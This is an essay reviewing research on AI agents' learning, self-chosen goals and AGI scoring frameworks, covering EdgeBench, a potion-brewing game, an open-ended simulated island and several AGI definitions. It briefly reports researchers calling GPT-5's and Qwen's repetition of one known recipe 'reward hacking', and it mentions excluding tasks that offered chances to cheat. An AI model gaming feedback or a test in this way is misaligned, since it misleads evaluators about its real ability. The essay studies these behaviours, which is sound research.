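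*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) suggests mathematically that the problem gets much worse when a judge scores many things separately. With a small, fixed number of criteria, the hidden test set needed to keep best-so-far scores accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When there are many criteria and any weighting of them might matter, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would require about twice as many test cases in the first situation and ten times as many in the second. Agents learn from EdgeBench's rich feedback, so its designers can't avoid this problem by removing the feedback. Scoring the final work once on fresh cases would show how much of the improvement was real.

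### Do newer models learn faster?

To compare generations of models, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.87 on average. They defined learning speed as the points a model gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In a trend fitted to the leading models, it doubles roughly every three months. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions set a new best score.

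Something clearly improved, but it may not have been the ability to learn from experience. Two models can write equally poor first drafts even if one knows far more about the subject. If the more knowledgeable model spends the next two hours applying what it learned in training, its score will rise quickly even if it ignores the judge. Running each model for the same two hours without feedback would help separate learning from feedback from the use of prior knowledge. Points are also an awkward unit for measuring a doubling, because a model that starts near 7 can gain at most 93 points, so the trend must eventually end however well future models learn.

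### Checks from outside ByteDance

ByteDance develops its own models, so it has a commercial interest in which abilities the field measures. Favouritism is less of a concern in the main study's ranking, because none of the five models is ByteDance's. But outsiders can rerun only part of the work. The project's web page, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), lists 51 released tasks, including all eight games but only four of the 39 scientific tasks.

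The AI company General Reasoning has used the released tasks to test its own model, which it trained to work in teams. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports 784 runs on 49 of the tasks, leaving out those with faults or opportunities to cheat. The researchers fitted the same formula for a single agent and for three sizes of team. The single agent reached half its ceiling in only 0.30 hours but finished at 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it had a short $t_{\text{mid}}$ and a low ceiling. Zarov and colleagues show that another group can use the curve on a different model, but this isn't a full replication because they didn't set out to check the three-month doubling or repeat the restart experiment.

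EdgeBench's main result is a curve, so *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) is unfair to criticize it for judging only the final product, as it does similar tests. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) makes a point that is harder to answer, that scoring tasks independently can't show whether doing one task made an agent better at the next. EdgeBench starts every task afresh, so an agent that spent twelve hours on vehicle routing can't apply what it learned to job scheduling. Continual Learning Bench, which *EdgeBench* discusses, tests improvement over a series of tasks, but it has only six.

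EdgeBench also lacks learning curves for people. The expert hours describe how much work the tasks involve, not how quickly an expert's score would rise. *EdgeBench* cites a comparison by Mang and colleagues in which agents levelled off on programming-contest problems while strong human competitors kept improving. If the same happened on EdgeBench's tasks, an agent could be well ahead of a person after two hours and behind by the end of the week.

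As in ARC-AGI-3, someone else sets the goal of every task, and the agent chooses only how to reach it. GPT-5.5 decided to work on the black holes' motion before perfecting the detector signals, but it did so because the judge's marks showed that it could gain points there.

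## Letting a model choose its own goals

EdgeBench states the goal of each task, while ARC-AGI-3 has a hidden win condition that the agent must work out. The alchemy game that Molinaro and colleagues gave to people and language models has no win condition. The player picks a potion, tries to brew it, and picks again.

### Six potions and 144 free choices

Each of the six potions has a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. The player can see how many ingredients a potion needs but has to discover the recipe by trial and error. The game offers four ingredients each time, such as mushrooms, a butterfly, a horseshoe and a frog, so there are $4 \times 3 = 12$ possible two-ingredient recipes and 24 four-ingredient recipes. Some potions use other potions as ingredients. After each attempt, the flask either fills or stays empty. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving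 one can help with another.

The game assigns the potions in 12 practice trials, then lets the player choose freely for 144 trials. A surprise test follows, in which the player must make each potion four times without feedback, along with two new potions whose recipes can be deduced from the others. Without this test, a player who found one recipe and repeated it 144 times would look like an expert. People earned no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely for its own sake.

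Molinaro and colleagues measure the variety of a player's choices with goal entropy, which works like AgentOdyssey's score for varied actions but isn't scaled to a maximum of 1. A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0, one who divides the trials equally between two potions scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and one who chooses all six equally often scores $\ln 6$, or 1.79. A separate measure, repetition, is how often the player chooses the same potion twice in a row. A player can score high on both, since someone who spends 24 trials on each potion in turn has the highest possible entropy but repeats the previous choice 97% of the time.

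The table gives averages for 175 people and for 50 runs of each model. Centaur is a language model that its developers trained further on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in free trials | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in test, familiar potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
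| Correct in test, new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Repeated the previous potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 usually brewed the same easy potion for the whole session. In at least half of its runs, it was right on nearly every free trial, so it had probably found a recipe during practice and kept using it. Its median test score was 17%, the score a player gets by knowing one recipe in six and missing the rest. Qwen3 32B behaved similarly.

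Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, though its attempts nearly always failed. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the structure of the game the same, its success rate in free trials rose from 7% to 45%. With made-up words in place of the potions, the rate was only 17%. So the model could follow the format, and changing the story was enough to make it search better.

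People spread their choices widely. In Molinaro and colleagues' example version of the game, four of the six potions are easy ones that need two ingredients, so random choices would land on an easy potion 67% of the time. People chose easy potions 61% of the time, so they didn't avoid the hard ones. Once they had learned some recipes, many seemed to rehearse them in a regular cycle.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to this. It tried nearly as many different potions as people did and learned the familiar recipes better. But its runs varied much less than people did. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people, some of whom learned every recipe and some hardly any. On all the measures combined, every model differed more from the person most like it than people typically differed from each other.

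### Reasoning, personas and GPT-5.4

Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, so its results in the table involve hardly any deliberation. In a follow-up, they asked three models to reason for up to 100 words before each choice. GPT-5's choices became even less varied, with goal entropy falling from 0.12 to 0.04. It succeeded in 99% of its free trials, and its test score rose from 22% to 32%. Gemini's choices became more varied. It repeated itself less than people do and got every familiar recipe right in the test. Qwen also tried more potions, and its test score doubled to 38%.

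A hundred words is very little for models that can reason for thousands, and the researchers left the reasoning out of the history the model saw on the next trial. A model that decided to learn all six potions in order would have had to think of the plan again each time. The follow-up therefore doesn't settle how GPT-5 would choose with its full ability to reason.

Telling the models that they were university students taking part for course credit made little difference to GPT-5 or Qwen, but it made Gemini more methodical than a typical student. Gemini went through all six potions in a fixed order ten times on average, compared with twice for people.

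GPT-5.4 played the original game through a web page, as the human participants had, at a medium reasoning setting. It repeated the previous potion 84% of the time, had a goal entropy of 0.30 and was right in only 27% of free trials. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients even when they didn't work. The researchers acknowledge that some of this could come from trouble reading or clicking on the screen. Still, a newer model and more reasoning didn't produce the variety seen in people. Nobody has published the same comparison for the models that now lead ARC-AGI-3.

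A model can also fall short of its abilities when someone else sets the goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by testing a model separately on the parts of a task, estimating how well it would do on the whole task if it used all of its relevant abilities, and comparing that estimate with its actual performance. For example, a model that can measure blocks accurately and stack them might still build a poor tower because it stops measuring too early, which is a failure to pursue the goal fully rather than a lack of skill. Most of the models they tested didn't use their full ability, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. The measure requires an assigned goal, so a model could get a perfect score without choosing one for itself.

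### When being unlike people is an advantage

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as "reward hacking", meaning that the models used a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems harsh, because the prompt describes a game in which you create potions, and GPT-5 created one nearly every time. Nobody asked it to learn six recipes. Its choices are poor only if the free trials are for learning. Most people apparently treated them that way without being told to.

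Other differences aren't faults at all. To find a two-ingredient recipe, people often tried the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on in the order on the screen. That way they only had to remember the last combination they had tried. No model did this nearly as often, but the models had a complete list of their past attempts in the prompt and didn't need the trick. (Shortening the list didn't make them adopt it.)

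Molinaro and colleagues took a second game from another group's research. The player scores points by filling nets with crab, octopus or fish. A net holds only one kind of animal, so switching to another means losing the catch. The amounts on offer change from round to round, sometimes suddenly. People tend to stick with a half-full net after switching has become the better choice, so a model that copied them would make the same mistake. The researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching has to be before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. For an ideal player this is 0. It was 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini, 2.67 for Qwen and 4.55 for GPT-5. It was −1.68 for Centaur, which gave up on nets too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

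Gemini was slightly less stubborn than people and filled about as many nets (39.0, compared with 38.6 for people). Qwen was about as stubborn as Gemini but filled only 34.1, partly because it made worse choices when it switched.

Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that matching people is not always desirable. They are mainly concerned that researchers have started to use language models in place of human participants, and that some automated research systems rely on a model's judgment of what is interesting. When a model replaces human participants, any difference from people is an error. In automated research, a model that chooses to brew the same potion 144 times is a bad guide to what to study next, even if people would do the same.

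### Ten rounds with nothing to do

In the alchemy game, the player still chooses from a list on every trial. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave models no such list. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. He told each model in the prompt that it was an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration", that it had no external task and that it could do what it wanted. The model could store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. After each cycle, the software passed the model's output back to it and started the next cycle.

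The runs fell into three patterns. In seven runs, including all those by GPT-5 and o3, the model gave itself a project and worked through it. In one run, o3 began with how ants find food and moved on to an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and then found four bugs by going through the code in its reasoning.

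In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its notes first instead, so it tried again, predicting only what kind of action it would take. The other seven runs, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, were philosophical. One Opus run went from the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, to theories of consciousness.

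The models had few other options. They could only write notes and send messages, so they were bound to write about something. The prompt also described them as existing in cycles with a persistent memory, which may have encouraged them to reflect on what they are. In the Gemini run, the operator told the agent that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate its interests, and the agent then chose "emergence" as its first topic.

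Szeider notes that some of the models were consistent across runs. This is less surprising because he ran them with little or no randomness in their choice of words, which makes repeated runs more alike. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Grok 4 had the least random setting and still showed a different pattern in each of its three runs. He attributes the behaviour to training on human text and doesn't claim that the models are self-aware. None of them asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after the session ended.

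A much smaller model chose simpler tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told Qwen3-4B to propose a task, carry it out with tools for running code and handling files, and save a summary for next time. When left to choose, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter. These are standard beginner exercises, and the researchers attributed them to the model's training data.

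The agent also repeated itself. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it tended to propose the same one in the next run. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged curiosity, and then it often reread the same ones. It responded sensibly when a user asked for something newer, but it didn't save the request and soon reverted. Nachkov and colleagues think such models have probably never been trained to propose tasks and could learn to do it better. Since this agent had to invent a task at a fixed step in every run, its repetition may be due as much to poor notes as to a lack of ideas.

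### Thirteen agents on an island

In the fullest test of this kind, from MIT, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (*Is this machine playing?*, 2026) gave a coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island. The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent reads their positions and shapes from a list, and can move, stop, jump, pick up, place and throw. The simulation has no scoring system. Hitting something hard enough with the rock produces new cubes, which the designers kept hidden to see whether agents would discover it.

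The main experiment used 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7, each of which spent 30 hours on the island. The software opened every session with the word "Begin". Each hour, it cleared the conversation and reset the island but kept the agent's files. These included a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques, and the agent could add its own programs.

All 13 agents found things to do. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, mounted the ring on a ledge to play basketball, and set up ten cubes as pins and bowled at them with the rock. After it threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Agent 1 put eight cubes around a structure it had named the Cathedral and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the fastest in the second hour and the slowest in the thirtieth. Agent 12 never got onto a raised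 platform, but it made a different picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat.

Some agents also rested. After building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then answered each automatic message with a single full stop.

Agent 10 is the best example of an agent setting its own standards. It was trying to juggle two cubes, and its program reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. This was impossible, because a cube thrown at the speed it used takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent noticed and worked out that it had mostly been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It cancelled the record, although nothing in the world would have penalized it for keeping it, and tried again under stricter rules. In the notation of Colas and colleagues, it had chosen both the goal $z_g$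 and the measure of success $R_g$, and it corrected the measure when it turned out to be too easy to satisfy.

Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four marks of play described in the literature on humans and other animals. The agents made up unnecessary rules, returned to old activities with variations, pretended that objects were something else, and pursued goals that served no further purpose. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoy it.

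### What thirty hours of play were worth

To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave each of them an hour on a new island with an assigned goal. They did the same with 13 inexperienced agents, which had the same model and software but blank notes. The experienced agents had explored without knowing what they would be tested on.

One goal was to put as many objects as possible on top of the Spire. The experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the inexperienced ones 3.5. Another goal was to build as many towers of five cubes as possible. The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two towers, so building more requires the trick with the rock. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 inexperienced ones. If experience made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. The most towers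 built by an experienced agent was 16, and the most by an inexperienced one was 6.

The experienced agents also did better at throwing a cube onto the Spire without climbing. Only three of them failed, compared with more than half of the inexperienced agents. But the groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower, and two experienced agents built towers of only four cubes, shorter than any inexperienced agent's.

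Exploring could help an agent even within the hour. One inexperienced agent built two towers, calculated that twelve cubes were not enough for a third, and declared the goal met. It then explored, carried the rock down from a ledge and noticed that a new cube had appeared. After experimenting with throwing the rock, it had enough cubes for five towers.

The comparison shows that 30 self-directed hours are better preparation than none, but not that play is better than other ways of learning, because no group was assigned 30 hours of practice or told to spend 30 hours studying the island's physics. Many of the useful discoveries came from behaviour that looks more like testing hypotheses than playing. For instance, after an unusually long throw, one agent guessed that a cube keeps the speed of the body that throws it. It then predicted that a throw made while falling wouldn't go as far, and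 confirmed this.

### Erasing one idea from an agent's notes

The agents' network weights never changed, so anything they learned had to be in their files. To check this, the researchers copied one agent, deleted every mention of a single idea from the copy's notes, and compared the two agents in five one-hour runs on each of the four goals.

Agent 2 had recorded that throwing the rock hard produces cubes. Without that knowledge, it averaged two towers instead of six, but its scores on the other three goals, which didn't need the trick, stayed the same. This is hard to explain if the editing had only left the notes confusing or incomplete.

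Agent 7 had written in its notes that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position instead. After the researchers deleted this false belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Agent 12 had a similar problem, but the researchers didn't edit its notes. It had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts the body by about two centimetres, and had told its future self that climbing was a dead end. It never climbed anything in its 30 hours or in the test. Like the agent in UltraHorizon's genetics laboratory, it reached one wrong conclusion and then stopped investigating.

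Agent 1 had learned to throw while jumping, which sends a cube much higher. At least six agents discovered this technique. The designers hadn't known that the island allowed it, because GPT-5.5 had written that part of the simulator and added the effect without being asked. When the researchers deleted the technique, agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire, up from one minute. But it got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. A true belief can also do harm if it leads an agent to choose a more impressive method over one that works better.

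The researchers selected these three agents, and the five runs repeated the test with the same notes instead of using five independently acquired sets. The results are good evidence that the notes carried particular skills in these agents, but we can't infer from them how often an agent's notes do more harm than good.

### Whose goals were they?

The agents often ended their turn, as coding assistants do at the end of a task. Whenever they did, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even with these messages, agents that ran for several hours without a reset became less active and often fell into idling loops, so the researchers restarted them every hour. Much of the agents' persistence therefore came from the software. Cloos and colleagues regard these measures as temporary aids that better agents won't need, and note that the messages never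 include a task.

They are right that "continue" doesn't explain why an agent chose bowling. But a model trained to be helpful may treat "please don't stop" as a request for more activity. The hourly reset probably also shaped what the agents did. Agent 12 began each session by reading a list of its earlier pictures and choosing a subject that wasn't on it. An agent that lost its work every hour but kept notes on what it had built had a reason to return to the same activity and vary it. Letting some agents keep what they built would show how much of that pattern comes from the reset.

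The instructions also included a personality file, SOUL.md, which described each agent as naturally curious, easily bored and in love with exploring. To test its effect, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. This answers the most obvious objection, that the personality file produced the variety, although five runs could miss a moderate effect. The shorter version also kept the templates for the memory files, which include instructions to record techniques, mark hypotheses and note what evidence would confirm them. The agents read these instructions every hour, so they still had some encouragement to experiment.

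Other models provide better evidence that the prompt isn't responsible. The researchers gave the full instructions, including the personality, to five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6, and these did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time tidying their files and resting. Each model ran in its own company's software, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference. But the same request to be curious doesn't produce the same behaviour in every setup, so much of the variety must come from Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the prompt.

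Language models produced most of the descriptions of the behaviour, which raises a different problem. Claude Opus 4.7 read the agents' transcripts and labelled each stretch of time from a list that already included basketball, bowling and juggling. Claude Opus 5 rated the episodes for the four marks of play. A model from the same family as an agent might be too ready to accept that agent's account of what it was doing. The researchers tried to prevent this by removing the models' names from the transcripts and telling the judge to count only actions with a visible effect on the island. They also wrote in the prompt for their catalogue of episodes that finding none was acceptable.

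The judge's scores rose from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, with Opus scoring about five times as high as Haiku on each mark of play. But these scores are summed over separate episodes, so an agent that did more things would get a higher total without being more playful. The counts of towers and of objects on the Spire are more reliable because they don't depend on anyone's idea of play.

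The agents' goals may also come from their training data. Claude has read an enormous amount about people playing basketball, drawing constellations and building memorials, so it is unsurprising that an agent with a ring and some cubes thinks of a hoop. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorized examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island didn't exist during training and the agents learned things there that improved their later performance. This reply is convincing about the agents' techniques, because agent 1 could not have read what happens to a cube thrown in mid-jump on that island. It is less convincing about their goals, since an agent could learn a great deal about a new world while doing only familiar human activities there.

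A goal can be one's own even if the idea behind it is borrowed. A child who rolls a ball at a row of bottles has usually seen bowling somewhere. Nobody set or listed the agents' goals, so they count as generated, unlike the six potions. But they don't meet the stricter requirement that the agent produce them through a fully internal process, because the software had to keep prompting the agents for more. A harder test of originality would use a world in which human games make little sense, perhaps one where objects don't fall or can't touch each other. If agents still developed activities with their own rules and standards there, those activities would be much harder to trace to the training data.

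## Combining many abilities into one score for general intelligence

An AI system might be excellent at mathematics, poor at interpreting pictures and unable to remember anything from the day before. Scoring how close it is to general intelligence requires deciding which abilities to include, how much weight to give each, and whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

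*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory has a few broad abilities, such as visual processing, which divide into many narrow ones.

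Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad abilities 10 points out of 100, so that breadth counts for more than excellence in one area. They divide each ability's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation.

Many of the tasks are human tests or adaptations of them. For induction, the AI takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. It does the puzzles once in pictures and once in words. In each form, it gets no points if it does worse than the median person, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 from the 90th. For adaptation, it sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate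 this task to the games in ARC-AGI-3, so all the gains that models made on those games in 2026 might add only one point to their totals.

The standard is higher than the definition suggests. Full marks for induction are set at a level that nine in ten people don't reach. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone "highly proficient" in every area they test, not just anyone with a degree. They don't report what an actual well-educated adult would score.

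| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

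Both models got zero for storing new memories. In these tests, the examiner tells the AI something new, such as a phone number, a named cipher or a 3,000-word story. After the AI has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the examiner asks about it in a new session with external tools switched off. A model with fixed weights and an empty context window has nowhere to store what it was told. However, the rules don't make clear whether the AI's own notes count as an external tool. If notes are allowed, a system that kept them as well as the best of the MIT island agents might earn several of the ten points without changing its weights.

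The 57% is of little use for judging current models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition is a list of tasks judged by hand with the best available tests, not a fixed set of questions. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

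### Nine perfect abilities and one missing

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, long-term memory storage. If $s_i$ is its score on ability $i$, the arithmetic mean, which is what equal weights produce, is

$$A = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i = \frac{9 \times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\%$$

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10} = (1^9 \times 0)^{1/10} = 0$$

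A second system that scores 90% on every ability also has an arithmetic mean of 90%, and its geometric mean is the same. The arithmetic mean therefore doesn't distinguish the two systems, although only the second could remember its user's name the next day.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means depends on whether other abilities can compensate for a missing one. Ten points of mathematics always make up for ten points of memory in the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean is zero if any ability scores zero, however high the other scores are.

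Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but also argue against relying on it alone. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with an overall score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also describe "capability contortions", in which strength in one area masks weakness in another. For example, a very long context window can stand in for long-term memory, but they expect this to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

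Whether a person or machine can compensate for a weak ability depends on the job. A brilliant mathematician with amnesia could still prove a theorem in an afternoon but couldn't manage a building site for a year. In EdgeBench's 12-hour tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well when the harness regularly cleared its conversation as when it didn't, as long as its files and notes survived. So files and notes can substitute well for memory during half a day of programming, but this result doesn't show that they would over a year.

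The geometric mean isn't a good solution either. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide all the progress between them. A grader's decision about one limerick could also give GPT-5 a single point for memory storage, which would raise its arithmetic mean from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't calculate a total score, so it doesn't have to choose which mean to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

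Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on tasks that its developer has never seen, with an independent third party checking the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. In the example above, the system would score at the top of nine scales and the bottom of the tenth, and they would conclude that it doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. They admit that nobody has yet established how much a weakness in each faculty matters in practical work.

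Percentiles can mislead too. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. If the faculties were independent, a system exactly at the median on each would match only $(1/2)^{10}$ of the sample, or one person in 1,024, on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the system would match only one person in 11. The problem is much smaller at the 99th percentile, where a system would match $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of people on all ten even if the faculties were independent.

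Averaging causes the same problem within each faculty. Executive functions, for example, include setting goals, planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks, resolving conflicts and working memory. Burnell and colleagues note that the simplest way to score the faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks. A system that planned very well but never set a goal could then still get a good score. They suggest that more sophisticated statistics might be more informative, and ask testers to report the uncertainty of every score.

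So far, the framework has no results for real systems. Burnell and colleagues print only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind announced the framework in March and launched a contest to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

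### A cup on the edge of a table

The Tong Test, named after the Chinese word for "general", gives much more weight to what an agent does without instructions. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that no finite list of tasks can establish general intelligence, since if 100 tasks aren't enough, 101 won't be either. They propose testing agents in a simulated world that can keep producing new tasks.

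They define a task as a pair of sets of states:

$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}})$$

In one task, $\phi_{\text{initial}}$ contains every arrangement of a room in which a certain cup is empty, and $\phi_{\text{target}}$ contains every arrangement in which it is full. Because these are sets, the rest of the room can vary. States also include what the characters in the room believe, so a task can be social as well as physical. The software would generate tasks by combining objects, states and actions, and build a new 3D scene for each.

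An agent gets a level from one to five in each of five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and another for its values. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in motor skills. The agent's level in each of the six depends on the hardest tasks it can complete, and the result is a list of six numbers.

To test values, the designers put the agent in a scene without giving it a goal. In one scene, a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table, and they watch whether the agent moves it. Another has a crying baby, and another has a hundred-dollar bill on the floor, which the agent might mistake for rubbish. The value levels range from survival needs up to the good of the group.

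Nobody has told the agent to move the cup, so this tests more than the pursuit of a stated goal. But the designers decided in advance that moving it is the right thing to do. An agent that used the cup as a bowling pin, as the agents on the MIT island might have done, would be generating its own goal but would get no credit for concern about safety. The test measures whether an agent chooses goals that people approve of, which is sensible for a household robot, rather than how well it invents goals.

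Peng and colleagues also planned an adapter for models that lack one of the abilities, such as a language model without a body. The platform would supply the missing ability with its own software. The score would then reflect both the model and the added software for perception or action, so a tester would need to separate their contributions.

The project has published results for only part of this plan. In June 2026, *General Testing*, the website of BIGAI, the institute behind the test, described separate tests of values and autonomy but showed no scores for them. It did rank models on two sets of tasks in simulated homes. On a set based on activities from early childhood, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 24.53 and GPT-5 scored 21.54. On the other, with tasks generated to suit each new home, GPT-5 scored 60.76 and people scored 74.74. All the models shown were from 2025.

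### Where prediction, memory and goals count

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a world | No score of its own | No score of its own | No score of its own |
| Memory | 30 points out of 100 | One faculty of ten, separate from learning | No score of its own, but learning has one |
| Self-directed goals | Not scored | One of six executive functions | Observed when testing values |
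| Final result | One total and ten scores | Ten percentiles | Six levels |

None of the three gives a separate score for predicting what an action will do. In *A Definition of AGI*, the nearest items are common sense (2 points), planning (1 point), and spotting physically impossible events in videos, which is one of five tasks in visual perception. Burnell and colleagues divide the ability among knowledge of causes, planning, and solving problems about physics. The Tong Test puts the agent in a world that the tester simulates, but the agent might complete tasks there by habit, without predicting anything.

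A model can therefore do well on the items closest to simulation and still be a poor simulator. GPT-5 earned the full point for planning, yet the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on CivWorldBench than it would have by predicting that changes to a game would have no effect.

Memory gets much better coverage. The 30 points for it in *A Definition of AGI* cover working memory, storage and retrieval. Burnell and colleagues also include discarding outdated information and remembering to do something later, such as buying milk when one gets to the shop. Both matter in long tasks, but tests that only ask questions about a conversation can easily miss remembering to do something later.

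Burnell and colleagues ask whether a system can set and maintain goals. They leave what it tends to do, which they call its propensities, out of the ten faculties. An agent that sits idle on an island may be unable to think of a goal, or may be able to but not inclined to, so a score for ability alone wouldn't predict which agents build towers when nobody asks them to.

### Objections to the scores

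Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. People who do well on Raven's matrices usually do well on other mental tests, so a psychologist can infer a lot from one result. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this correlation may not hold for AI, which is one reason they give reasoning the same weight as every other ability. They treat the matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning, not of overall intelligence.

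Equal weights are reasonable when we don't know how much each ability matters, but the score still depends on the choice of weights. When people's abilities rise and fall together, most sensible weightings rank people in much the same order. But a model's abilities are so uneven that the weights can change its score a lot. GPT-5 would score 63% if memory storage counted for nothing and 44% if it counted for 30% of the total.

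The frameworks also disagree about which abilities to include. Speed accounts for a tenth of the AGI Score, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues think speed is worth measuring but leave it out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks. They call their list a starting point, since they expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines and some machine abilities to have no human equivalent. Using human abilities makes sense for testing whether a machine can do the range of things a person can, but it is harder to justify as a measure of intelligence in general. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across all tasks, which none of the three totals or profiles directly measures.

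Another objection is that a model can match a human score in a different way from people. It might look up a historical date that a person would have to remember, or it might have practised on thousands of puzzles like the ones in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search tools when testing knowledge and recommend rephrasing questions to detect memorized answers. Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge what a system achieves, not how it does so, and would test it with its built-in tools. They concede that its apparent intelligence then depends partly on its harness, and that people in the comparison should have the same tools.

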